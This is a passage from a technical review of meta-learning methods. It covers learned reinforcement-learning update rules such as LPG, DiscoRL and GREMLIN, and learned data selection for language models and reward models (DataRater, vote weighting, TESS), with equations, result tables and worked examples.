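Several of the same researchers had tried this five years earlier. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Its student outputs action probabilities $\pi$ and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that have no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps of play, the rule network gives each step a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The student's parameters $\theta$ then change in the direction

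$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one less likely. The second term pulls $y$ towards $\hat y$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the pull. At first the predictions are useless, so the rule has to learn both what the student should predict and how to use the predictions.

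The rule's inputs are the reward, a signal for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the student's predictions for the current and next situations. They don't include the screen or the identity of the action, so the same rule works in games with different displays and controls.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments, made up of ten grid worlds and five chain problems. In the chain problems, the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. LPG's students did better than students trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, in most of the 15 environments. A variant of LPG that used conventional value estimates instead of learning what to predict did much worse.

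The researchers then tried LPG on Atari games. Its students beat human players on 14 of them, but LPG did worse than A2C overall. Transfer improved quickly as the researchers added training environments, especially the chain problems. But they had to choose settings such as the student's learning rate by hand for the new games, as with an ordinary algorithm.

The choice of toy environments also matters. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) changed the grid worlds during training, favouring those where the learned rule did worst relative to a reference algorithm. The resulting rule, GROOVE, was trained only on grid worlds but did significantly better than LPG on Atari.

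### How DiscoRL trains its students and its rule

A DiscoRL student has more outputs than an LPG student:

- a policy $\pi(s)$
- a vector $y(s)$ that depends on the situation and a vector $z(s,a)$ that also depends on the action, both without an assigned meaning
- an ordinary estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return from each action
- an auxiliary prediction $p(s,a)$ about the policy

The rule supplies the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the student minimises

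$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{x\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat x,x_\theta)\Big]$$

where $x$ stands for each of the three outputs in turn, $D$ is again a measure of distance between distributions, and $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. Unlike in LPG, $\hat\pi$ is now a full set of target probabilities.

The rule is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that processes a short stretch of play from the last step to the first. The target for one step can therefore depend on rewards and predictions from later steps, which makes bootstrapping possible. The network has 754,778 parameters according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of the released network to other software, compared with about 200,000 for LPG.

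Oh, Kemaev and colleagues train the rule by running a large population of students at once, each in its own environment and all learning from the same rule network. They compute a meta-gradient for the rule by applying the chain rule through a window of each student's updates, as for a learned reward.

Suppose a student has two actions and picks the first with probability sigmoid($u$), starting from $u=0$. The rule sets a target probability of 0.8 for the first action. With a step size of 1, the update raises $u$ by $0.8-0.5=0.3$, and the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.574. If only the first action earns a reward, of 1, the expected return is now about 0.574 and would rise by about 0.244 per unit of $u$. Since $u$ rises one-for-one with the target, the rule should set a higher target for similar records in future. The meta-gradient averages these effects on return over the whole population,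 so it favours targets that help in many games.

The window covers only part of a student's training, so the meta-gradient can have short-horizon bias. People also designed much of the system, including the student's network, the auxiliary outputs, the distance measure and the procedure for training the rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

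The unassigned predictions contain information that the student's policy and value estimates lack. They often spike before a large reward, and they encode how varied the student's future actions will be. When the researchers disturbed the predictions for later steps, the targets for the current step changed a lot, so the rule had learned its own form of bootstrapping.

### Scores on training games and on new ones

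Oh, Kemaev and colleagues trained two update rules. Disco57 trained on 57 Atari games. Disco103 trained on the same games plus ProcGen, a collection of games that generate new levels at random, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. The table, based on *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, separates results on training games from results on new ones.

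| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Training games: 13.86, above earlier hand-designed rules | Training games: similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen | New games: above the published methods in the comparison | Training games: higher than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | New game: competitive | New game: human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New game: third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | New game: higher than Disco57 |
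| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | New game: lower than Disco103 | New game: close to the best result, by MuZero |

The Atari figure, 13.86, is an interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. Researchers normally scale Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, and on that scale 13.86 is far above human level. Disco57 also took less time on Atari than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game.

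The score of 13.86 comes from the training games. The students were new, so it is evidence of student transfer, but the rule could have become specialised in Atari. The results on ProcGen and NetHack are better evidence of task transfer, because Disco57 had trained on neither and their observations and actions are very different from Atari's. On NetHack, it reached third place without hand-written subtasks or extra rewards made for the game. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for students with many more parameters and much more training data than those it trained with.

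All of these benchmarks are games or game-like worlds in which the student picks from a fixed list of actions. The results don't show whether the rule could train a robot that has to choose a force from a continuous range for each joint.

Training Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, with 128 students at a time. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores, nearly twice as many core-hours, with 206 students. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much play as three ordinary training runs on each of the 57 games, or 171 runs in total. It took more computation than those runs would have, because the program also had to backpropagate through the students' updates. The trained Disco103 network is public, so later users don't need to repeat this training.

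### More training environments

Disco103 did better than Disco57 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to both rules. This fits the earlier finding with LPG that more training environments improve transfer. But Disco103's training environments were more varied as well as more numerous, and its training used more compute, so we can't tell from comparing the two rules how much each difference contributed.

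In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of tuning fixed and changed only the number of tasks. Their program, DiscoGen, can generate about 99 billion tasks, such as "write a loss function for image classification", although about 97 billion of them come from one of its 14 fields, multi-agent reinforcement learning. For each task, a language-model agent writes an algorithm while testing it on some data sets, and DiscoGen then scores the algorithm on others.

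The researchers had a second language model revise the agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's earlier results. The 30 revisions used a single task in one condition and 5, 10 or 30 different tasks in the others. The table gives the resulting agents' Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.

| Number of tasks | New tasks in familiar fields | Tasks in new fields |
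|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Ratings rose with more tasks in both columns, but by less in new fields. There, the rating with 30 tasks was 41 points higher than with 1 task, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the 95% intervals for the two ratings overlap slightly. In familiar fields the lead was 102 points, which corresponds to winning about 64%.

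These ratings are for data sets that the agent could not use while writing its algorithms. There was no such trend in the ratings on the data sets it could use, so a researcher who looked only at those data sets would have missed the benefit of more tasks.

This is only indirect evidence about DiscoRL, because the outer loop changed a written instruction, whereas DiscoRL changes a network's parameters. Thirty tasks is also a small number. Still, the result suggests that variety helps even without more tuning.

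### A rule trained on random games

If variety matters most, a program could generate the training games. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried this with games made from random neural networks. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and the student has four actions and 128 steps per episode. One random network determines how each action changes the state. The reward has two equal parts: a penalty whenever the student's action differs from the output of a second random network, and a score that a third random network computes from the next state.

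Many random games are pointless, so Gaspard kept only those in which Double DQN, a variant of the well-known hand-designed algorithm DQN, learned to beat simple patterns such as repeating one action. Gaspard then used DiscoRL's method to train a rule from random parameters on sixteen of these games. Training took about 225 million steps of play, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. Each student trained for 100,000 to 1 million steps before a new one replaced it, while DiscoRL's students trained for 20 to 200 million.

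On four generated games that the rule had not trained on, new students covered on average 96% of the distance between random play and DQN, similar to their results on the training games. The harder test used six games designed by people, with five students per method on each game and 4 million steps per student. In the four Atari games, marked "RAM" in the table, students received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen.

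| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout (RAM) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders (RAM) | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert (RAM) | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest (RAM) | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six games, so something it learned from random games was useful in ordinary ones. But the untrained rule is a weak baseline, because its outputs are essentially random. GREMLIN closed between 19% and 65% of the gap from the untrained rule to DQN, far less than on the generated games. Its results also varied a lot between students. On Space Invaders, three students scored at least 271, close to DQN's average, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

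Gaspard trained only one rule, so luck may have played a part. Gaspard also did not train a rule for the same number of steps on simple hand-designed tasks such as grid worlds, so it is hard to tell whether random neural games are especially good training material or whether any set of solvable tasks that takes little compute would do. The generated games gave a reward at every step, so they may have offered little practice in working towards a distant goal, as in Acrobot, where the agent must first build up momentum.

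The same experiment independently tested Disco103. Its students had higher average scores than DQN's on Qbert and Seaquest but lower ones on the other four games. They learned almost nothing on Breakout, which was one of Disco103's training games, although it had trained with image-based students. The students in this experiment were small, trained only briefly, and all used the same learning rate, and these differences from DeepMind's conditions probably hurt Disco103. It was probably also hurt by the final test, where DQN students played their best action while the learned rules' students drew actions at random from their policies. Even so, Disco103's high Atari score depends at least partly on the kind of student and the length of training, and one cannot yet expect the rule to beat DQN on every small problem.

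### A partner that is also learning

In all of DiscoRL's training environments, the response to an action stays the same while the student learns, but it changes if the student has a partner who is also learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 with learning partners, mainly against MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. Most of the main experiments ran each comparison 12 times, with different random starting conditions.

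In a preliminary test on three simple team games, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs. In a navigation task from the main experiments, two simulated robots had to reach their goals together. The Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07 after about 131,000 steps. But when Luo and Li paired the trained student with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The student's own skills had not improved, and the team's gain depended on the partner's learning.

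With eight times as much training, Disco103's average return rose above MAPPO's, 1.83 to 1.74. Luo and Li present this as a reversal in Disco103's favour, but the evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.053 in one of their two statistical tests. The return also includes credit for getting close to the goals. MAPPO, the hand-designed algorithm, was clearly better on task completion, the measure closest to the purpose of the task. Its teams completed the task in 95% of episodes, compared with 68% for Disco103. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 95% for MAPPO and 46% for Disco103.

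The other main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The table gives the average score for delivered soups. The last two columns are averages over the same ten unfamiliar partners. The untrained scores are calculated from the changes that Luo and Li report.

| Algorithm | Trained student with its own partner | Trained student with unfamiliar partners | Untrained student with unfamiliar partners |
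|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| MAPPO | 18.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

Disco103's and MAPPO's students both scored lower with unfamiliar partners after training than before it. Some of these partners were programs that could cook competently, and an untrained student presumably left most of the work to them. After training, MAPPO's students blocked or bumped into their partners in 28% of steps and Disco103's in 13%. Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103's students scored over three times as much as MAPPO's with unfamiliar partners, but they did so because their scores fell less, which isn't evidence that they learned to cooperate with strangers.

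Disco103 was also more sensitive than MAPPO to the source of its partner's experience. In a flocking task, one robot can shelter another from the wind. Disco103's average return over training was 0.31 when the partner learned from the same flights as the student, and −0.44 when the partner learned from a separate simulation. MAPPO's return was about 0.45 in both cases.

Luo and Li also tried to adapt the rule by continuing its training for 512 updates with a partner that was also learning. In navigation, students of the adapted rules gained less with unfamiliar partners, on average, than students of the original Disco103. In Overcooked, the effect was unclear. This extra training was very short compared with the original, so a rule trained on team games from the start might still do better.

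The comparison with MAPPO is between complete systems that differ in their networks and use of past experience as well as their update rules. Luo and Li tried nine combinations of settings for both systems and found that Disco103's behaviour barely changed, so poorly chosen settings are a less likely explanation.

### Flexible networks and simple formulas

A large rule network can represent many update rules, including ones that work only in its training environments, so it can overfit more easily than a short formula. Goldie and colleagues examined this trade-off in their 2025 comparison of ways to meta-learn reinforcement-learning algorithms. The comparison included LPG and several learned components that each replace one part of a standard algorithm, but not DiscoRL.

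One of these components limits how far a policy may move in each update. Goldie and colleagues used evolution to train a neural network to do this. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write formulas for it, starting from the one in PPO, a standard algorithm. The language model's formulas did significantly worse than the network in the training environments but performed best in new ones. These formulas had stayed close to PPO, which people had already found to work on many problems.

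The advantage of simple formulas disappeared for a more complicated component, an optimiser with a dozen kinds of input. When o3-mini had to write an optimiser that kept no memory of earlier steps, it used the inputs poorly, and many of its programs produced errors. For the version with memory, it wrote an optimiser very similar to Adam, which transferred better than the trained network but did worse in the training environments. The language model's optimisers also benefited from a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the new ones.

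The researchers trained an LPG rule on grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They then trained other networks to copy the rule's outputs on artificial inputs. The copies did better on average in MinAtar, perhaps because copying smoothed out some of the original's quirks, but the improvement for a copy of the same size was within the margin of error.

Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, because of the compute required, and tested it with 16 random seeds per environment. The variation across seeds shows how much students of the same rule differ, but not how much the rule itself would differ if it were trained again. The training sets were also small, in some cases a single simulated robot, so overfitting was more likely than with Disco103's 103 environments. The researchers could not test a language model against LPG, because the language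 model needs a working algorithm to start from, and no hand-designed algorithm makes LPG's kind of predictions, which have no meaning assigned in advance.

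## DataRater: learning which documents to train a language model on

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Much of this text comes from the web, and developers usually clean it with hand-written rules, such as deleting lines that don't end in a punctuation mark. They also decide by hand how much to take from each source. Google DeepMind's DataRater replaces such rules with a learned teacher that scores every document. Calian and colleagues argue that developers should only have to specify what they want at the end of training, and can then use meta-learning to find the documents that help achieve it.

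### How the scorer learns

The teacher is a transformer, the usual kind of network for language, with 50 million parameters. It reads a stretch of text of up to 2,048 tokens and returns a single number, $f_\phi(x)$. Within each batch $B$, a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{f_\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_{j\in B}e^{f_\phi(x_j)}}$$

Four documents with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 get weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

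The student is a language model that learns from the weighted batch:

$$\theta_{t+1}=U\Big(\theta_t,\ \sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta_t)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the student's loss in predicting each next token of the document, and $U$ is the update rule of the Adam optimiser. After two such updates, the program measures the student's average loss on 128 held-out documents:

$$V(\phi)=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\in B'}\ell\big(x;\theta_{t+2}(\phi)\big)$$

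It then backpropagates through both updates to find how $V$ depends on the scorer's parameters, using MixFlow-MG to keep memory use down.

A simplified case shows which documents gain. If the student takes one plain gradient step of size $\eta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dV}{df_\phi(x_j)}=-\eta\,w_j\Big(h_j-\sum_{i\in B} w_ih_i\Big),\qquad h_i=\nabla V^{\top}\nabla\ell(x_i)$$

where $h_i$ measures how much a step on document $i$ lowers the held-out loss. Suppose four documents have equal weights and their values of $h$ are 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the first document's score rises and the last one's falls. The two in the middle stay where they are, although both help the student. The scorer learns which documents help more than the rest of the batch.

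The held-out documents come from the same data set as the training documents and contain the same proportion of junk. Removing junk from the training documents still helps the student predict the held-out ones, because the student learns little from a garbled document about other documents, garbled or not, and the garbled document's gradient is mostly noise. Calian and colleagues analyse a case in which each noisy document has the gradient of a clean one plus random noise. For every document to contribute the same amount of noise, its weight has to be proportional to one over the square root of the noise variance, so a document with four times the variance gets half the weight. In a toy experiment, they replaced varying fractions of each document's tokens with random ones. The amount of noise accounted for 16% of the variation in the weights at first, and 81% after 70 updates of the scorer.

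Meta-gradients from a single student are noisy and depend on how far that student has got. Calian and colleagues used three stabilisers:

- Eight students with 400 million parameters each train side by side, and the scorer's update is an average over all of them.
- Each student's meta-gradient first passes through its own Adam optimiser. Adam divides a gradient by a running measure of its size, so a student with unusually large meta-gradients cannot dominate the average.
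- The program periodically replaces students with newly initialised ones, so that the scorer learns from students at different stages.

The scorer trained for 8,000 updates. Scorers trained with students of 400 million parameters did better than those trained with students of 150 million, and student size mattered more than the number of students or the length of the window.

The finished scorer receives only the document, so it gives the same rating whether the student has just started training or has nearly finished. In a side experiment, Calian and colleagues added inputs that depended on the student's state. The weights of the different sources then shifted during training, which suggests that the most useful mixture changes. Calian and colleagues don't report how much worse the student does when the scoring rule stays fixed.

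### From weights to a filter

Once the scorer is trained, it serves as a filter, and the student gives equal weight to every document that passes. To discard a fraction $\rho$ and keep $N$ documents, the program scores $N/(1-\rho)$ of them and keeps the best. To discard 75% and keep 256, for example, it scores 1,024 documents and drops the lowest 768. (The paper prints the number to score as $N\rho/(1-\rho)$, but that gives 768, the number to discard.)

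This kind of filter compares documents within a batch, which is awkward when thousands of machines process a data set in parallel. Each machine can instead look up where a document's score falls in the overall distribution and keep it with the probability that the filter would have kept it in a random batch. If the filter keeps the best of every four documents, a document at percentile $p$ must outscore three others, so it is kept with probability $p^3$, which is 73% at the 90th percentile and 12.5% at the median.

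Filtering also takes compute. By a common rule of thumb, running a model on a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If filtering discards 75% of tokens, a scorer with 50 million parameters processes four tokens for each one kept, which takes $4\times2\times50$ million, or 400 million, operations. Training a student with a billion parameters on the kept token takes 6 billion, so filtering adds about 7%. Training a student with 50 million parameters takes only 300 million operations per token, less than the filtering itself. For small students, filtering therefore saves compute only if the scores are stored and reused.

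### Results on three data sets

Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of three data sets. C4 is strictly filtered web text, C4/noclean is a less filtered version of it, and the Pile, a mixture of many sources, is the least filtered. To choose how much to discard, they tried five rates from 10% to 90% with students of 50 million parameters. Discarding 10% of C4, 50% of C4/noclean and 75% of the Pile gave the lowest validation loss. The same rates were best for students of 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, so a search with the smallest students was enough.

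They then compared students trained on filtered and unfiltered text on seven measures: loss on the data set's own validation text, loss on Wikipedia, and accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Three data sets and four student sizes made 84 comparisons, and filtering improved the result in 73. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from only 12 pairs of student models. Of the 11 exceptions, six were on C4, three on C4/noclean and two on the Pile.

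The table shows some results for students with a billion parameters, before and after filtering. In HellaSwag, the student picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC Easy consists of school science questions.

| Training data | Share discarded | Validation loss | Wikipedia loss | HellaSwag accuracy | ARC Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% | 43.2% → 44.9% |
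| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% | 38.3% → 36.0% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% | 42.1% → 43.2% |

The gains on the Pile are clear. On C4, filtering lowered the validation loss by 0.01 and made the Wikipedia loss slightly worse, and several of the benchmark changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Calian and colleagues also measure how much less compute a student trained on filtered text needs to match the final score of one trained on unfiltered text. For the billion-parameter students, they report net reductions of between 6.6% and 46.6%, depending on the data set and the measure. These figures include the compute for filtering but not for training the scorer. They also leave out cases in which the student trained on filtered text never reached the other's score, as with C4 and Wikipedia.

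### Repaying the scorer's training

Training one scorer took about 58.4% of the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model. If filtering saves 20% of the compute for each later model of that size, the total savings exceed the compute used to train the scorer by the third model ($0.584/0.2\approx2.9$). This takes two models at the largest reported saving, 46.6%, and nine at the smallest, 6.6%.

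This is a fairly small amount of compute, but it is needed again for every new data set, since Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each one. The figure also leaves out the experiments that led to the chosen design, in which they trained several scorers and tested each by training more language models.

With larger models, the compute saved would exceed the compute spent on the scorer sooner. For a model that takes ten times as much compute as the billion-parameter one, a 20% saving would equal two full trainings of the billion-parameter model, more than three times what the scorer took. It isn't clear that the saving would stay at 20%, though. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, point out that two popular web data sets owe their benchmark gains to filters that remove 90% of the text, which makes them less suitable for long training runs such as the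 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. DataRater's billion-parameter students trained on about 25 billion tokens. Discarding three quarters of the Pile meant scoring about 100 billion tokens to get them, and a run of 15 trillion at the same discard rate would need 60 trillion. A developer without that much text would have to repeat documents or accept worse ones, so the best discard rate would probably be lower. The best discard rates did stay constant as the students' training grew from about 1.3 to 25 billion tokens, but even the longest of these runs was far shorter than Llama 3.1's.

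### Is this more than ordinary quality filtering?

On the Pile, the documents with low scores included:

- text with the wrong character encoding, or with errors from scanning
- large amounts of white space, and characters that cannot be printed
- lists and tables of numbers, and private security keys
- English in capital letters throughout
- text in languages other than English, which makes up less than 3% of the Pile

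The outer loop identified such text as bad without anyone specifying that it was, which is impressive. But a programmer could write rules for most of these items, and developers already use many such rules.

The usual learned alternative to DataRater is a classifier. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes it, the classifier learns to tell a small set of high-quality documents from the bulk of the pretraining text, and developers keep the highest-scoring documents. Someone has to choose the good examples, and a document scores well if the classifier can distinguish it from ordinary text, whether or not it helps a student model learn. DataRater's scores depend on the student's learning, so they could in principle pick up something a classifier would miss.

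Calian and colleagues don't test this, because their only baseline is unfiltered data, but their results allow a rough comparison with hand-written rules. A billion-parameter student trained on C4/noclean scored 35.0% on HellaSwag, and DataRater's filter raised this to 36.9%. A student trained on ordinary C4, which hand-written rules had cleaned, reached 50.3% without DataRater, and also did better on the other four benchmarks and on Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair to DataRater, because its outer objective was to predict more C4/noclean text, not to do well on benchmarks. Still, a developer who wanted a good general-purpose model would have done much better with the rules, and adding DataRater to them gained little.

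There is some evidence that the method can learn preferences other than cleanliness. In another side experiment, Calian and colleagues used conversations selected by people as the held-out data, and the scorer strongly favoured forums, podcasts and the question-and-answer site Quora. They give no results for students trained on the data this scorer selected. The main results are consistent with the scorer being a good automatic quality filter. To show that it does more than filter for quality, it would have to beat a classifier at the same discard rate.

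A filter that works well on average can also make the student worse in particular areas. A student trained without tables or French will be worse at both, and the five benchmarks, all in English, wouldn't reveal it. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out data underrepresents some groups of people, the scorer may learn to discard text about them.

### Transfer to students of other sizes

In the experiments, a scorer trained with students of 400 million parameters also helped newly initialised students with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. This is useful because developers can train the scorer with small models and apply it to somewhat larger ones. But all the students had the same type of architecture and training recipe, so the results don't show that the scores suit other kinds of language model.

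Task transfer was much more limited. The benchmarks were new to the scorers, but each scorer filtered only the data set it had learned from. Nobody applied the Pile's scorer to C4, for instance, and Du and colleagues interpret the use of separate scorers as a sign that transfer between data sets is hard. The procedure for training a scorer was reusable, though that doesn't show that a trained scorer is. Calian and colleagues used C4/noclean to choose the number and size of the students and how long to train the scorer, then kept those settings for the other two data sets.

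### Reusing data weights for larger reward models

Driss and colleagues, whose teacher weighted Arena votes, went further in size in October 2026. Their students were reward models, which give each chatbot answer a score. The student's loss on a vote is

$$\ell=-\log\text{sigmoid}\big(r_\theta(\text{preferred answer})-r_\theta(\text{other answer})\big)$$

where $r_\theta$ is the student's score for an answer. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69, and it falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

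The researchers learned weights at half a billion parameters in two forms. One was a list with a separate weight for every vote, which is a teaching output. The other was a rule, which is a teaching policy:

$$w=\log\big(1+e^{\,a^{\top}z+b}\big)$$

$z$ is the numerical summary of the question and the two answers, and $a$ and $b$ make up the teacher's 4,609 parameters. Unlike DataRater's softmax, this formula weights each example independently of the rest of the batch.

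Driss and colleagues used these frozen weights to train the larger reward models, of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 45,000 votes and 5,000 expert-checked science comparisons. At every size, both the list and the rule gave a lower loss on held-out science comparisons than equal weights. The largest model was 14 times the size of the student that the teacher had learned with, compared with two and a half times for DataRater. But Driss and colleagues briefly adapted pretrained models from a single family, Qwen2.5, and these probably have more in common than language models trained from scratch.

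The list and the rule performed about equally well on the votes used to learn them, although the rule had roughly a tenth as many parameters. Only the rule could weight new votes. In another experiment, the outer objective was to rank chatbots in the right order, measured by a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.648. A rule learned on 50,000 votes and used to weight all 92,000 raised it to 0.915. Learning a separate weight for every vote raised it slightly more, to 0.925. Rules learned on fewer votes did worse.

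#### Longer windows

Driss and colleagues also differ from Calian and colleagues on how many of the student's updates a meta-gradient needs to cover. They usually divided the student's training into ten segments and computed exact meta-gradients through each. With 50,000 examples in batches of 128, a segment is about 39 updates long. Results were much worse when they shortened the segments to one or a few updates, and they suggest this may partly explain why some earlier researchers had little success with learned weights.

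Calian and colleagues had found almost no difference between windows of two and eight updates. Both findings could be right. Eight updates may be too few to show the benefit of a longer window, or the window may matter less when the held-out data resembles the training data, as it did for DataRater. If the first explanation is correct, DataRater's scorer would improve with windows of dozens of updates, but nobody has tried this at the scale of pretraining.

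#### Weights that depend on the goal

The reward-model experiments give better evidence than DataRater's that learned weights can do more than remove junk. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, judge pairs of answers, and added 110,000 of its judgements to 45,000 human votes. Its choices agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture produced a worse reward model than the human votes alone, but with learned weights it did better than either source by itself. In another experiment, they mixed in 10,000 votes flagged as coming from bots or malicious users. The weights of those votes fell during the outer loop, much as garbled text got low scores from DataRater, though a good quality filter might have done the same.

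The ranking experiment also shows that the best weights depend on the outer objective. With equal weights, the rank correlation was 0.541 in one test. Weights learned to predict individual votes raised it to 0.565, and weights learned to rank the chatbots raised it to 0.625, so a single score for general quality could not have served both objectives equally well. Training the reward model directly on the ranking measure gave only 0.325, so the measure worked much better as the teacher's objective than as the student's.

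Driss and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a small, clean target set can be more useful for choosing training data than as training data. In their example, a linear model learns from plentiful data in which half the labels are correct and the rest contain a small systematic error linked to an irrelevant feature. More of this data does not remove the error, and the target set is too small to correct the model by fine-tuning. But the target set is large enough to identify a subset of the plentiful data that gives nearly the right answer. As the plentiful data grows, the error of a model trained on the best subset goes to zero, while the error after ordinary training and fine-tuning does not. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice. It therefore explains why weighting can work, but does not guarantee that meta-gradients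 will find the right weights.

A small target set is also easy to overfit. For questions that require expert knowledge, Driss and colleagues had 3,000 comparisons for the outer objective, which they used to learn weights for about 155,000 votes. The first few weight updates lowered the loss on separate test questions. Later updates kept lowering the loss on the 3,000 target comparisons but raised the test loss, so the researchers used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop.

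## TESS: why learned data selectors fail on new data

A data selector saves much more computation if researchers can train it on a small data set and apply it to a larger or different one. In October 2026, Du and colleagues claimed that nobody had shown such transfer for selectors trained through the student's validation loss. They traced the problem partly to the usual training loss and proposed a replacement, TESS (Transferable Example Scoring and Selection).

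### New documents and new data sets

The claim that learned data selectors fail on new data is too strong, because it doesn't separate new documents from new data sets. Calian and colleagues trained DataRater's students and its scorer on separate parts of the same data set. The batch sizes, rather than this split, show that the finished scorer rated new documents. Each of the scorer's 8,000 updates used eight students and three batches of 128 documents per student, so its training used at most 24.6 million documents. To supply a billion-parameter student with the best quarter of the Pile, the scorer had to rate about 49 million. Unless the program repeated documents, at least half of these were new to the scorer, and filtering still helped. But each scorer rated only documents from the data set it was trained on.

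For images, a learned selector had already worked on new data sets. *CMW-Net* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) trained a weighting network on CIFAR-10 photographs, many of them deliberately mislabelled. The network received only an example's current loss and the size of its class. The frozen network then raised an existing method's accuracy from 35.6% to 39.5% on ImageNet-LT, an image set in which some classes are much rarer than others. On WebVision, a large collection of labelled web images, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.9%, but that student also trained for longer and learned from corrected labels, so the weights may explain only part of the gain.

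TESS is still an advance, because it was tested across text data sets with language models as students, and it offers an explanation of why learned selectors often fail to transfer to new data.

### How weight gathers on one example

This loss comes from *ScaleBiO*, a penalty method that Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used to learn one weight for each data source, such as a collection of chat logs. Du and colleagues applied the method to single examples and let a network set the weights.

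ScaleBiO compares student $u$, which learns only from the training data, with student $\theta$, which also learns from the target data. The value of example $i$ is the difference between their losses on it, $\Delta_i=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(\theta)$. A high value suggests that the example has something in common with the target data. With $S=\sum_i w_i$ for the total weight, the ScaleBiO loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\Delta_i}{S}=-\bar\Delta$$

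where $\bar\Delta$ is the weighted average value. The quotient rule gives its derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{S\Delta_i-\sum_j w_j\Delta_j}{S^2}=-\frac{\Delta_i-\bar\Delta}{S}$$

Gradient descent therefore raises an example's weight only if its value is above the weighted average. As the best examples gain weight, the average rises, and other useful examples fall below it.

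Take four examples with values of 4, 3, 2 and −1. The first three are useful and the last is harmful. All four weights start at 1 and cannot go below zero. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so with very small steps the sum of the squared weights stays at 4. The gap between any two weights above zero grows in proportion to the difference in their values. These two facts determine the whole path:

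| Moment | Value 4 | Value 3 | Value 2 | Value −1 | Weighted average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Harmful example reaches zero | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0 | 3.17 |
| Third example reaches zero | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Second example reaches zero | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

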